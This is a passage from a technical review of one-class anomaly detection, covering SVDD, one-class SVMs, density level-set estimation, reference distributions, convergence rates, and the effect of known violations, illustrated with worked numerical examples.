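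SVDD can also use known violations. Each violation z adds the constraint |φ(z) − a|² ≥ R² − ξ, with its own slack and penalty weight. In the earlier disc example, the violations near (2, 0) change nothing, because the smallest ball around the acceptable examples is the disc itself, which already excludes them. The straight line accepted about 64% of the unacceptable area in the box, whereas SVDD with an ordinary ball accepts almost none. This example favors SVDD because A is itself a ball.

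When A has another shape, using a known violation can make the estimate worse. Suppose the acceptable examples fill a flat rectangle, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −0.2 and 0.2. The smallest disc around them has radius 1.02 and contains a known violation at (0, 0.8). To put that point on or outside the edge while keeping every acceptable example, the centre must move down by a third of a unit and the radius must grow to 1.13. The accepted area rises from 3.27 to 4.03, and the lowest accepted point moves from y = −1.02 to −1.47, so the disc now accepts more violations below the rectangle. A Gaussian kernel can avoid this by bending the boundary.

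Known violations also make the optimization harder. Requiring a point to stay outside a ball is not a convex constraint, so an algorithm may find only a local optimum. Görnitz, Kloft and Brefeld encounter non-convexity when they extend SVDD to a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples.

### The one-class SVM

The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) present in the journal version of *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, uses a plane instead of a ball. It maps the examples with φ and looks for a plane that separates most of them from the origin, as far from the origin as possible. Moguerza and Muñoz (2006), in *Rejoinder*, write the problem as follows:

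minimize ½|w|² − b + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here w is perpendicular to the plane and b is the offset. The rule accepts x when w·φ(x) ≥ b. The same steps as before give the dual:

minimize ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

The solution is w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), so the score of a new point is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), a weighted average of its similarities to the support vectors. The constraints on the weights and the meaning of ν are the same as in SVDD. If ν = 1, every weight is 1/n, and with a Gaussian kernel the score becomes an ordinary kernel density estimate, up to a constant factor.

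SVDD and the one-class SVM coincide whenever k(x, x) is the same constant c for every x. The first term of the SVDD dual is then always c, and what remains is to minimize the same double sum under the same constraints. The weights agree, so a = w. Expanding the condition for lying inside the ball, |φ(x) − a|² ≤ R², gives

w·φ(x) ≥ (c + |w|² − R²)/2,

which is the one-class SVM's rule with the right-hand side as b. Geometrically, every φ(x) lies on a sphere of radius √c, and the ball and the plane cut the same cap from it. Ruff and colleagues note this equivalence for the Gaussian kernel, where c = 1. It explains why, as Khan and Madden report, the two methods perform comparably in practice. Both also work best with that kernel.

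### Which kernels close the region

With a Gaussian kernel and a positive offset b, the one-class SVM always accepts a bounded region. Let r be the largest distance of any training example from the origin of the original space. A point x with |x| > r is at least |x| − r from every example, and the weights add up to 1, so

f(x) ≤ exp(−(|x| − r)²/(2σ²)).

Acceptance requires f(x) ≥ b. Every accepted point therefore satisfies

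|x| ≤ r + σ√(2 ln(1/b)).

For example, with r = 1, σ = 0.5 and b = 0.3, no point farther than 1.78 from the origin can pass. Because f is continuous, the region also contains its boundary, so it is compact.

With a Gaussian kernel, the offset b is automatically positive when ν < 1, because the best b for a fixed w equals the score of one of the training examples, and every example has a positive score. Setting b to zero by hand would make the classifier accept the entire space.

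A one-class SVM with the linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y, does not give a bounded region. It accepts x when w·x ≥ b. If w is not zero and the rule accepts x, it also accepts x + tw for every t ≥ 0, because the score rises by t|w|². If the examples fill a unit disc centred at (3, 0) and ν is small enough that the rule keeps them all, it accepts every point whose first coordinate is at least 2. If the disc is centred at the origin, no line can separate the examples from the origin, and the solution w = 0, b = 0 accepts the whole plane. SVDD with a linear kernel does enclose the examples, since it fits an ordinary ball. The two methods are not equivalent here because k(x, x) = |x|² varies from point to point.

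Khan and Madden call this dependence the "problem of origin", following Campbell and Bennett's criticism that the origin acts as a prior assumption about where violations lie. For a linear kernel the assumption is arbitrary, because moving the zero point of a measurement changes the rule. A Gaussian kernel depends only on differences between points, so shifting all the data shifts the region with it. The score approaches zero only far from all the examples, so the assumption is now that violations are unlike anything in the acceptable data. This closes the region in every direction, including directions in which nobody has recorded a violation.

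### What the method estimates

Boundedness says nothing about whether the region approaches a meaningful target as the sample grows. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, settle this for the Gaussian kernel. They write the method as a search for a function f that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ penalizes large or rough functions and λ plays the part of ν. The kernel in their analysis is scaled to integrate to 1. They let n grow and σ shrink at a suitable rate while λ stays fixed.

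In the limit, the average becomes an expectation under Q and the penalty becomes λ times the integral of f². The problem can then be solved separately at each point x by minimizing h(x)·max(0, 1 − f) + λf², where h is the density of Q. For f < 1, the derivative is −h(x) + 2λf, which is zero at f = h(x)/(2λ). If h(x) is greater than 2λ, the minimum is at f = 1. So 2λf converges to h, capped at 2λ.

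Thresholding f therefore recovers the level set where h ≥ ρ, for any level ρ between 0 and 2λ. Vert and Vert measure success by excess mass, the probability of a region under Q minus ρ times its volume. The true level set maximizes excess mass, and the learned region's excess mass converges to that maximum. The usual cut-off, f = 1 in this scaling, corresponds to ρ = 2λ, just outside the range their theorem covers. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) concludes from the result that the solution approximates the tail of the density but can be very bad elsewhere. The tail is usually the part that matters for finding a boundary.

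The target is therefore a level set of Q, which may differ from A. When the acceptable examples are spread evenly over the unit disc, h is about 0.32 inside it and zero outside, and every level between those values gives the disc. But in the earlier example, where the density falls to zero at the rim, a level that keeps 95% of the probability gives a smaller disc than A, and more data would only bring the learned region closer to that smaller disc. Khan and Madden report the same weakness in SVDD, which starts rejecting acceptable points in sparse regions when the density varies widely.

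Convergence can also be slow. For examples spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, Vert and Vert's upper bound on the squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(4 + 3d)). Halving the bound takes 32 times as many examples in two dimensions and about 131,000 times as many in ten, though the actual error may fall faster. The theorem also assumes that the acceptable examples come from a bounded region.

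### Choosing the kernel width

In practice the sample is finite and someone has to choose σ. Suppose a one-way road has two lanes whose centres are 4 metres apart. Half of the acceptable examples are cars in the centre of the left lane and half are cars in the centre of the right lane. Straddling the line between the lanes is a violation. By symmetry, each lane gets half the total weight. The score midway between the lanes is exp(−2/σ²), and the offset b is the score at the centre of either lane, ½(1 + exp(−8/σ²)).

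With σ = 1 metre, the midpoint scores 0.14, below the offset of 0.50, so the rule rejects straddling. With σ = 2 metres, it scores 0.61, above the offset of 0.57, and the rule accepts every position between the lanes. The rule begins to accept the midpoint when σ reaches about 1.81 metres, or 45% of the distance between the two groups.

A very narrow kernel memorizes the examples. Suppose 1,000 examples are spread evenly over the unit ball in 100 dimensions and σ = 0.2. Two random points in this ball are typically about 1.4 apart, so their similarity is about 10⁻¹¹. Because the similarities are so small, the weights and the offset all come out near 0.001. A new acceptable point scores far less than a millionth, so the rule rejects it. The rule accepts nearly all of its training data and almost nothing else, although ν is 0.05. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that the accepted share converges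 to the intended one as the sample grows, but 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions can be very far from that limit.

A rule that has memorized its training examples rejects held-out acceptable ones, so testing on these reveals memorization. The test does not detect the filled gap, because a car in the centre of either lane is accepted at both kernel widths. Tuning σ only to avoid false rejections therefore favours wide kernels. Tax and Duin note that examples of one class support only one side of the boundary, which makes it hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction.

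Their remedy is to scatter artificial points evenly around the acceptable examples and measure the share that the rule accepts. This share estimates the volume of the accepted region, and one can choose σ and ν to keep both this volume and the rejection of acceptable examples low. In the road example, this would favour σ = 1 over σ = 2. The artificial points must come from a region that fits closely around the data. In 30 dimensions, a ball fills only about 2 parts in 10¹⁴ of the smallest cube around it, so hardly any points drawn from the cube would test the boundary. Tax and Duin draw them from a ball instead, and Khan and Madden report that this was feasible in up to 30 dimensions.

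### Repeated violations and irrelevant features

These methods are attractive mainly because they give an explicit boundary without strong assumptions about the distribution, according to *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025). They do assume that the training examples are acceptable and that distance in the chosen features is meaningful.

The parameter ν can leave a few unnoticed violations outside the set if they are scattered. A violation far from all the other examples has almost no similarity to anything but itself, so its score is at most about 0.02 when n = 1,000 and ν = 0.05. The rule rejects it if b is higher than that.

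The rule still accepts violations that resemble one another, as the level set did earlier. Suppose 25 of the 1,000 examples are copies of one violation, far from everything else. If the rule rejected them, each would have the maximum weight of 0.02, so the score at that spot would be 25 × 0.02 = 0.5. The remaining weights would also add up to 0.5, so no other example could score noticeably higher. An offset high enough to reject the violation would then reject practically all 1,000 examples, but ν allows at most 50. The rule must therefore accept the violation, even though it makes up only 2.5% of the data. Raising ν to 0.1 would halve the weight of each copy and might exclude them, but it would also let the rule reject up to 100 examples, most of them acceptable.

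Irrelevant features also weaken the method. Suppose each feature of acceptable behavior follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and a violation shifts one feature by 4 standard deviations. A rule that uses only that feature and rejects 5% of acceptable behavior will accept about 2% of these violations. If 99 features unrelated to the violation are added, a ball that rejects 5% of acceptable behavior has to extend to a squared distance of 124 from its centre. The average squared distance is 100 for acceptable points and only 116 for violations, so the ball accepts about 70% of the violations. A wide Gaussian kernel behaves similarly, because its region becomes more spherical as σ grows, while a narrow one again leads to memorization.

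An enclosing ball gives every feature the same importance. Classifiers trained on a few similar violations have nearly the opposite problem, because they may ignore most features. Projecting the data onto a few well-chosen features before fitting the ball makes it more sensitive to violations in those features, but the accepted region is then unbounded in every direction the projection discards.

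## Density level sets and the choice of reference distribution

As the sample grows, a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel approaches a level set of Q. Statisticians also estimate level sets directly, and their theory shows more clearly what determines the boundary when there are no recorded violations.

### Excess mass

The level set L contains the points x where h(x) > ρ. Because h is measured relative to μ, h(x) = 3 means that acceptable examples are three times as common around x as points drawn from μ.

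The excess mass that Vert and Vert used, with μ in place of volume, gives every region S a score,

E(S) = Q(S) − ρμ(S),

where the second term is a penalty on size. The score equals the integral of h − ρ over S with respect to μ. Points where h exceeds ρ add to this integral and points where h is below ρ subtract from it, so no region scores higher than L. A region that differs from L loses |h − ρ| at each point it wrongly includes or leaves out, which makes mistakes close to the boundary of L cheap.

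L also has the smallest μ-measure among regions that contain at least as much acceptable behavior as L. If Q(S) ≥ Q(L), the inequality E(S) ≤ E(L) implies ρ(μ(S) − μ(L)) ≥ Q(S) − Q(L) ≥ 0, so μ(S) ≥ μ(L).

In the earlier disc example, let μ be uniform over the box and let ρ = 1. Acceptable examples are uniformly distributed over the disc, so h is about 31.8 inside it and zero outside. The disc has an excess mass of 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. The region x ≤ 1.5, the accepted side of the widest-margin line, has 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, and the whole box has zero. All three regions contain every acceptable example, so their excess masses differ only because of the penalty on size.

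### Two families of estimator

A plug-in estimator replaces h with an estimate and keeps the points where the estimate exceeds ρ. The usual choice is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each example and adds up the bumps. An excess-mass estimator finds the region directly, without estimating h. It searches a class of regions, such as convex sets, for the region S that maximizes the share of examples in S minus ρμ(S).

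The class of candidate regions has to be limited because, as Saavedra-Nieves, González-Manteiga and Rodríguez-Casal (2014) point out in *A comparative simulation study of data-driven methods for estimating density level sets*, the best region without any restriction is the sample itself, which contains every example and has no volume. But Cadre objects, in *Kernel estimation of density level sets*, that convex and star-shaped classes rule out densities with several separate peaks, and that the search takes a lot of computation. Plug-in estimators assume no particular shape, but they depend heavily on the bandwidth, the width of the kernel bumps.

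Saavedra-Nieves and colleagues compared methods for estimating level sets on 18 one-dimensional densities, using 1,000 samples of 1,600 points from each. Their excess-mass method required the user to specify the number of intervals in the level set in advance, and its error was very sensitive to that number. Guessing too many intervals tended to do less harm than guessing too few. Among plug-in methods, bandwidth rules designed for ordinary density estimation did better overall than rules designed for level sets.

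### Classifying against points from μ

Steinwart and colleagues showed that finding a level set is the same problem as telling acceptable examples from points drawn from μ. Suppose each training point comes from Q with probability 1/(1 + ρ), labelled "acceptable", and otherwise from μ, labelled "violation". A classifier that accepts the region S makes a mistake when it rejects a point from Q or accepts one from μ, so its risk, the probability of a mistake, is

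R(S) = [1 − Q(S)]/(1 + ρ) + ρμ(S)/(1 + ρ).

Multiplying by 1 + ρ gives (1 + ρ)R(S) = 1 − Q(S) + ρμ(S), and therefore

E(S) = 1 − (1 + ρ)R(S).

The region with the largest excess mass has the smallest risk. This also follows from comparing the two kinds of points around each x. They occur in the ratio h(x) to ρ, so "acceptable" is the better guess exactly when h(x) > ρ.

This result justifies engineers' existing practice of scattering artificial points over the space, labeling them as violations and training an ordinary classifier. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, in *Density Level Detection is Classification*, compared an SVM trained this way with the one-class SVM. One data set described a computer's network traffic by 12 features for each of 11,664 hours, and μ was uniform. The SVM trained on artificial points had the lower risk at every level they tried. That risk counts mistakes on uniform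 points, so the test shows that this SVM found a better level set but doesn't show whether it would catch more intrusions.

Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, do the same with ReLU networks and use no known violations. They prove that the accepted region converges to the level set at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two sample sizes, so they recommend at least as many synthetic violations as acceptable examples. They use a uniform μ, which they call "the simplest and most unbiased choice", because they know nothing reliable about future attacks.

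### The boundary as an assumption about violations

A uniform μ is still an assumption. Steinwart and colleagues remark that μ and ρ together amount to a model of the anomalies. Comparing the level-set rule with Minter's, which accepts x when πh(x) ≥ (1 − π)w(x), shows why. If violations come from μ, the two rules agree when ρ = (1 − π)/π. So μ is a guess about where violations occur, and ρ is a guess about how common they are. If 95% of behavior is acceptable, ρ should be about 0.05.

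Suppose that acceptable examples follow a standard Gaussian distribution on a line and that ρ = 1. Different choices of μ then give very different regions:

| Reference distribution μ | Accepted region |
|---|---|
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | −1.66 to 1.66 |
| Uniform from −50 to 50 | −2.72 to 2.72 |
| Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 2 | −1.36 to 1.36 |
| Gaussian with mean 3, standard deviation 1 | everything below 1.5 |
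| Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | everything below −0.68 or above 0.68 |

The Gaussian centred at 3 represents a learner who assumes that future violations will resemble the known ones on the right. The region is unbounded on the left, as it was for the straight line in the disc example, and knowing both densities exactly does not change this.

The entries for the uniform distributions cover only the interval where μ has positive density. Beyond 5, a standard Gaussian has positive density and the first μ has none, so the ratio of the Gaussian density to μ is infinite and the rule accepts those points at any level. A sensible system would separately decide to refuse everything outside the interval.

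The same problem can arise inside the box. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on 53,875 normal connections from a public collection of network traffic. Three of the 41 original features, such as the protocol, are categorical, and coding each category as a column of zeros and ones brings the total to 119. A point drawn uniformly from the 119-dimensional cube has fractions in those columns. If μ covers the whole cube, the set of all correctly coded records has probability 1 under Q and 0 under μ, so its excess mass is 1, the highest possible. But attacks are correctly coded too, so this region accepts every one of them. A trained network may well find a better region, but the training objective does not require it to.

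### When the level set is bounded

Statisticians often use ordinary volume in place of a probability distribution μ, so that h is a density per unit of volume. Every level set with ρ > 0 then has a finite volume of at most 1/ρ, because its probability under Q is at least ρ times its volume and cannot exceed 1.

A region can have finite volume and still be unbounded. Suppose h = 1 on the intervals from 1 to 1.5, from 2 to 2.25, from 3 to 3.125 and so on, with each interval half as long as the one before. The total probability is 1, but the level set for ρ = 0.5 contains all of these intervals, so it is unbounded. Cadre excludes such cases by assuming a smooth density that tends to zero at infinity. The density is then below ρ outside some ball, so the set where it is at least ρ is compact. A Gaussian kernel density estimate satisfies the same assumption, so the corresponding plug-in region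 is compact whatever the data.

With any other μ, the set is bounded only if the ratio of the two densities falls below ρ far from the acceptable examples. It does if violations thin out more slowly than acceptable behavior in every direction, but violations recorded in a few directions provide no evidence that this holds in the others.

### How many examples a level set needs

Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, work with ordinary volume and make two main assumptions. Near the level, h must be smooth to some order β, where β = 1 roughly means a bounded slope. It must also not be too flat there: the region where h differs from ρ by less than ε has volume at most a constant times ε^γ. If h has a clear slope all along the boundary, γ = 1. The convergence rate then comes from three steps:

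1. A kernel estimate of bandwidth σ relies on the examples within about σ of a point, whose number is proportional to nσᵈ. Its random error is about 1/√(nσᵈ), and the error from blurring the density is about σ^β. Balancing the two gives an error of about δ = n^(−β/(2β + d)).
2. The estimate puts a point on the wrong side of the level only where h is within about δ of ρ. The volume of such points is about δ^γ.
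3. Each of them costs at most about δ in excess mass, so the total loss is about δ^(1 + γ).

Rigollet and Vert prove these rates, apart from a logarithmic factor in the volume. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates across all densities satisfying the assumptions, provided βγ ≤ 1. The density's smoothness hardly matters where its value is far from the level, because there the estimate only has to be on the correct side of the level.

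The flatness condition matters when, for example, the density is exactly 1/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and lower elsewhere. At ρ = 1/2 the level set is empty, but estimating the density as 0.501 on that interval would wrongly include all of it. Rigollet and Vert deal with this by raising the threshold slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

With β = γ = 1, and ignoring logarithms, halving each error takes this many times as much data:

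| Dimensions | Loss of excess mass | Misclassified volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10³⁰ |

*Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (Ohn, 2026) studies sets that vary with a covariate, such as the situation in which someone acts. The best possible rate for excess mass is again δ² up to logarithmic factors, as in the case γ = 1, but d is now the total number of behavioral and contextual features. Ohn also shows that the density estimate must be accurate everywhere, not just on average, to guarantee this rate.

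A learned region can have a small misclassified volume and still contain a serious local error. Suppose the true region is the unit disc, and the learned region adds a strip 0.001 wide running from the disc's left edge to the side of the box. The extra area is 0.004, but the rule accepts a point 4 units from the disc. The Hausdorff distance detects such errors because it is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point in the other.

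Singh, Scott and Nowak (2009), in *Adaptive Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, study this distance for densities on a cube of side 1. They assume that the level set has no arbitrarily thin parts and that, near the boundary, the difference between h and ρ grows at least as fast as the αth power of the distance from the boundary. The best possible rate is then (log n/n)^(1/(d + 2α)). With α = 1 and the unknown constant set to 1, a million examples give a distance of 0.06 in two dimensions and 0.39 in ten. Their estimator divides the cube into cells and keeps those where examples are dense enough, choosing the cell size without knowing α. It comes close to the best rate in theory, but Saavedra-Nieves and colleagues found its performance unsatisfactory with 1,600 points in one dimension.

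Assumptions about the shape of a level set can help in estimating it. *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets* (Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves, 2019) assumes that a ball of some radius r can roll freely around the outside of the level set and another ball around the inside. Its method keeps the examples whose estimated density is clearly above the level and fills the gaps between them, except where a ball of radius r would fit. To choose r, it finds the largest radius for which the filled region contains no example clearly below the level, so it uses the rarest acceptable examples as if they were known violations.

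If the density has p derivatives and a clear slope near the level, the Hausdorff distance shrinks at the slower of two rates, (log n/n)^(p/(d + 2p)) and (log n/n)^(2/(d + 1)). With p = 2 in ten dimensions, halving the distance takes about 128 times as much data, compared with 4,096 times under the assumptions of Singh and colleagues with α = 1. However smooth the density is, the second rate means that halving the distance takes at least about 45 times as much data.

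The dimension that determines the convergence rate can be smaller than the number of recorded features. *Granulometric Smoothing on Manifolds* (2024) gives the rate (log n/n)^(1/(d + 2)) for densities of bounded slope on a d-dimensional manifold (a curved surface inside the larger space). This offers some hope for data with many features but few degrees of freedom.

Any success in very high dimensions would have to depend on some structure of this kind. Zhou and colleagues' theorem bounds the misclassified volume at about n^(−1/(d + 3)) when the density has bounded slope and a clear slope at the level. With their 119 features, halving this bound would take about 5 × 10³⁶ times as much data.

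### What happens when the coordinates change

Even a perfect estimate of the density does not determine μ, and people can choose μ without noticing when they choose the units of measurement. Let x be a car's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and suppose acceptable examples are uniform on [0, 1]. With a uniform μ, h = 1 everywhere, so the rule with ρ = 0.9 accepts every speed.

Suppose an engineer instead records y = x², which is proportional to the car's kinetic energy. A short interval of length dx around x becomes an interval of length 2x dx, so the density at y is 1/(2x). This exceeds 0.9 only when x is below about 0.56, so the same rule now rejects 44% of acceptable behavior for the same cars.

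The problem remains even if the share of accepted behavior is fixed at 95%. If speed is recorded as x², the smallest region with that share leaves out the fastest 5% of cars, while if it is recorded as √x, the region leaves out the slowest 5%. The data give no reason to prefer either scale. A uniform distribution of energy, which is proportional to x², corresponds to a density of 2x for speed. Recording x² therefore amounts to assuming that violations are more common at high speeds, which may be reasonable for cars but was not learned from the examples.

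*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) proves that, for a density that is positive throughout a convex space, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates can make the distribution uniform, so that every point looks equally normal. Another can give the points almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

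Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that few engineers would choose such contrived coordinates, but their practical concern is that features often come from cameras and processing steps whose effect on density nobody has examined. A density ratio avoids the problem if μ is a fixed distribution over behaviors and changes coordinates along with Q. In the example, μ then also has density 1/(2x) at y, so the ratio stays at 1 and the rule accepts every car in either unit. Using the ratio requires someone to state explicitly how violations are distributed.

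### Whether rare behavior is unacceptable

Steinwart and colleagues base their use of level sets on the premise that anomalies are not concentrated, which is a claim about violations. Applying a level set as a rule of conduct requires the stronger premise that behavior is unacceptable where acceptable examples are rare.

The best argument for the rule is that it limits false acceptance even when little is known about violations. Suppose violations are nowhere more than c times as dense as μ. The worst such distribution puts a share cμ(S) of them inside the accepted region S, or all of them if cμ(S) exceeds 1. Among regions with the same rate of false rejection, L has the smallest μ(S), so it also has the lowest worst-case rate of false acceptance. If c is 10, a region that covers 1% of μ accepts at most 10% of violations.

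Some such restriction on violations is unavoidable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning to separate familiar from unfamiliar data is not always possible, even when the two never overlap. Treating rarity as suspicious is also easy to defend when rejection only means that a person reviews the behavior, because people have usually had more chances to notice the harms of common behavior.

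The worst-case guarantee fails, however, when violations concentrate inside the accepted region, and no choice of ρ can fix this if the recorded features miss what makes the violations harmful. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason some attacks look like normal traffic. They left out two of the nine attacks in one of their data sets because every method they tested did no better than chance on them. Their argument that a model which has found the boundary of normal behavior can flag anomalies without knowing what kinds exist therefore does not hold for such attacks.

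Low density also differs from low frequency. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey and the rest are shades of black. The black pixels are about a thousand times as common as the white ones but are spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so the two groups have the same density. A density rule therefore flags only the grey pixels, which are hard to tell from black, and misses the white ones, which a person would pick out as unusual.

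In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be extremely unusual. With 100 independent standard Gaussian features, the density is highest where every feature equals its average, but only about four examples in a million fall within 7 units of that point. Typical examples are about 10 units away. A density level set in this case is a ball around that point, so it accepts the centre even though acceptable behavior almost never occurs there. One proposed remedy accepts only points whose log-density is close to the average, which excludes the centre. Le Lan and Dinh show that this test also depends on the choice of coordinates.

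### What acceptable examples can measure

The misclassified volume is the natural measure of error, but computing it requires the true level set. Steinwart and colleagues know of no way to estimate this volume with guaranteed accuracy from acceptable test examples, and strongly believe that none exists. Suppose h is either 1% above ρ or 1% below it throughout half of the space. The true level set includes that half in the first case and excludes it in the second, so the error of a given region changes by half the space. Samples from the two cases are almost indistinguishable unless they are very large, and the gap between h and ρ could be far smaller than 1%. Singh and colleagues likewise find no natural way to measure the Hausdorff distance from data.

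Excess mass can be estimated because it barely changes between those two cases. The estimate is the share of held-out acceptable examples inside the region, minus ρ times the region's size under μ. With 1,000 held-out examples and a known μ(S), the estimate for a fixed region is within 0.043 of the truth at least 95% of the time. This is enough to compare two regions, but how far either is from the best possible score remains unknown. Steinwart and colleagues link the two kinds of error under a flatness condition like the one above. When γ = 1, the misclassified volume is at most a constant times the square root of the excess risk, though in practice we know neither the constant nor the lowest possible risk.

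One can compare methods at every level at once by plotting the size of the accepted region against the share of acceptable behavior it contains. A lower curve means smaller regions for the same share. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) likens this plot to the ROC curve, the standard plot of the two error rates for classifiers with labelled data. However, the size of the region measures false acceptance only if violations follow the reference distribution.

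Estimating the volume of a region can also be difficult. *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (2016) warns that researchers often use too few uniform points for this and get optimistic results. In the earlier ten-dimensional example, the unit ball fills about 2.6 parts in 10¹⁰ of the box. A ball of twice the radius has 1,024 times the volume, but 100,000 uniform points would almost certainly miss both balls, and the estimated volume of each would be zero.

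More points would make the difference detectable, but at ρ = 1 the excess masses of the two balls differ by less than one part in a million. The penalty on size becomes substantial only when ρ is in the millions or higher. Steinwart and colleagues see little use for levels far above 1, since these reject behavior that is much more common among acceptable examples than under μ. But with a uniform μ in ten dimensions, a tight boundary may require such a level.

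## What known violations add and what they distort

A level set depends on a guess about where violations occur, and known violations are the only direct evidence of where they do. Even a few can improve a rule. But a learner may treat the places where violations have been observed as the only places where they occur. If the known violations all resemble one another, the resulting rule can be worse than one that ignores them.

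### Describing acceptable behavior first

A learner can start with a classifier that separates acceptable examples from violations, or with a description of the acceptable examples, such as SVDD's ball, that it then adjusts using the violations. Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2013) argue in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* for starting with the description, because classifiers tend to miss new kinds of violation.

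In an experiment with artificial two-dimensional data, acceptable examples formed two round clusters and violations formed three. The score reflected how many violations a method caught at false-rejection rates of up to 1%. Classifiers clearly beat plain SVDD, which uses no labels, when the training data included all three violation clusters, but fell below SVDD's score of about 40% when it included only one.

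The formula for an ordinary SVM shows how such a failure can happen. With a Gaussian kernel, its score is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − Σⱼ βⱼ k(zⱼ, x) + b,

where the xᵢ are acceptable examples and the zⱼ known violations. The two sets of weights have the same total, and the SVM accepts x when f(x) ≥ 0. Far from all the training data, the similarities vanish and only b remains, so the sign of b decides.

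Suppose there are n acceptable examples and m known violations, all far enough apart that their similarities are negligible. The widest-margin solution scores +1 at every acceptable example and −1 at every violation. If each acceptable example has weight α, each violation has weight β, and the constant term is b, then α + b = 1, −β + b = −1 and nα = mβ, so b = (n − m)/(n + m). With 1,000 acceptable examples and 20 known violations, b is 0.96, and the SVM accepts everything not close to a known violation. A one-class SVM with the same kernel has no such constant and would reject any point far from all the examples.

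Görnitz and colleagues therefore keep SVDD's ball. Their method tries to place unlabelled examples and labelled acceptable ones inside it, and labelled violations outside it by a margin. They also partly solve the earlier problem of non-convexity, because with a Gaussian kernel a plane can replace the ball, and keeping a violation on the far side of a plane is a linear constraint. On the artificial data, their method beat all the others and reached its best score with only 15% of the examples labelled. Some of the gain probably came from cleaning up the training data, since plain SVDD treats unlabelled violations as acceptable.

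Their second test used web traffic and 27 classes of real attack, with no class in both the training and the test data. At first, labels made no difference, because plain SVDD caught the attacks as well as the other methods did. The researchers then disguised the attacks by adding common web headers. SVDD's score fell to 70%, while their method separated attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly with 15% of the data labelled. So known violations can help detect new classes of attack. But all the attacks in this test shared one disguise, so the training attacks resembled the test attacks in the feature that made them hard to detect.

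Researchers have since reported large gains from few labels using neural networks. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, Pang, Shen and van den Hengel (2019) train a network to give known violations scores well above the average for acceptable data. They measure performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is high when a method ranks violations above acceptable points. A random ranking scores roughly the share of violations in the test data. Known violations made up at most 1% of the training data, yet the network's average AUPR over nine data sets was 21% to 309% higher than that of four competing methods. They also warn that unseen violations may be very different from the known ones. An average over data sets does not show how well a method detects such violations.

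Many later researchers have followed the advice to start from acceptable examples. According to *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025), methods that use labelled defects are largely extensions of methods that don't.

### When known violations make detection worse

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested how training on one kind of violation affects the detection of others. In each of three data sets, they treated one class as acceptable and another as the known violations, then tested each remaining class separately. They compared networks trained on acceptable examples alone with versions that also used the known violations. They set every network's threshold to reject 5% of acceptable examples.

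One data set contains measurements of radio spectrum during normal use and four kinds of attack. Deep SVDD, a neural version of SVDD, trained on 20,000 normal measurements. Deep SAD, its counterpart that also uses known violations, trained on 20,000 normal measurements and 2,000 examples of one attack. The table gives the share of each attack that each network caught.

| Attack | Deep SVDD, no known violations | Deep SAD, 10 ms narrowband attack known | Deep SAD, unobstructed wideband attack known |
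|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, obstructed | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unobstructed | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Training on a narrowband attack made both narrowband attacks easy to catch, but detection of the wideband attacks fell by 61 and 49 percentage points. (The paper's text describes both drops as over 50%.) Training on a wideband attack caused no such drop. In their other data sets and models, Ye and colleagues also found that training on known violations did harm when those violations were close to acceptable behavior. In their distance measure, the narrowband attack was about 6 units from normal use and the wideband attack about 44.

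In an experiment on clothing images, tops were the acceptable class. With shirts as the known violations, Deep SAD caught 90% of pullovers, up from 13%, but only 29% of boots, down from 92%. Average detection across the eight classes it had not trained on rose only from 38% to 40%, which hides both effects. With sneakers as the known violations, detection of sandals rose from 30% to 99% and no class lost more than about a point, though another model lost 21 points on trousers with the same known violations. Training on both shirts and sneakers fixed the problem with boots, but detection of trousers, which resemble neither, fell from 32% to 5%.

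Ye and colleagues suggest that violations close to acceptable data change the scores more. This can make a rule miss other violations. Suppose acceptable behavior follows N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rule may reject 5% of it. Without known violations, the natural rule rejects everything beyond 1.96 on either side. If the known violations follow N(2, 1), rejecting only values above 1.645 instead raises the share of them caught from 52% to 64%. But the share caught from N(−2, 1) falls from 52% to about 0.01%. If the known violations follow N(6, 1), the two-sided rule already catches practically all of them, so a learner that starts from that rule would gain little by changing it.

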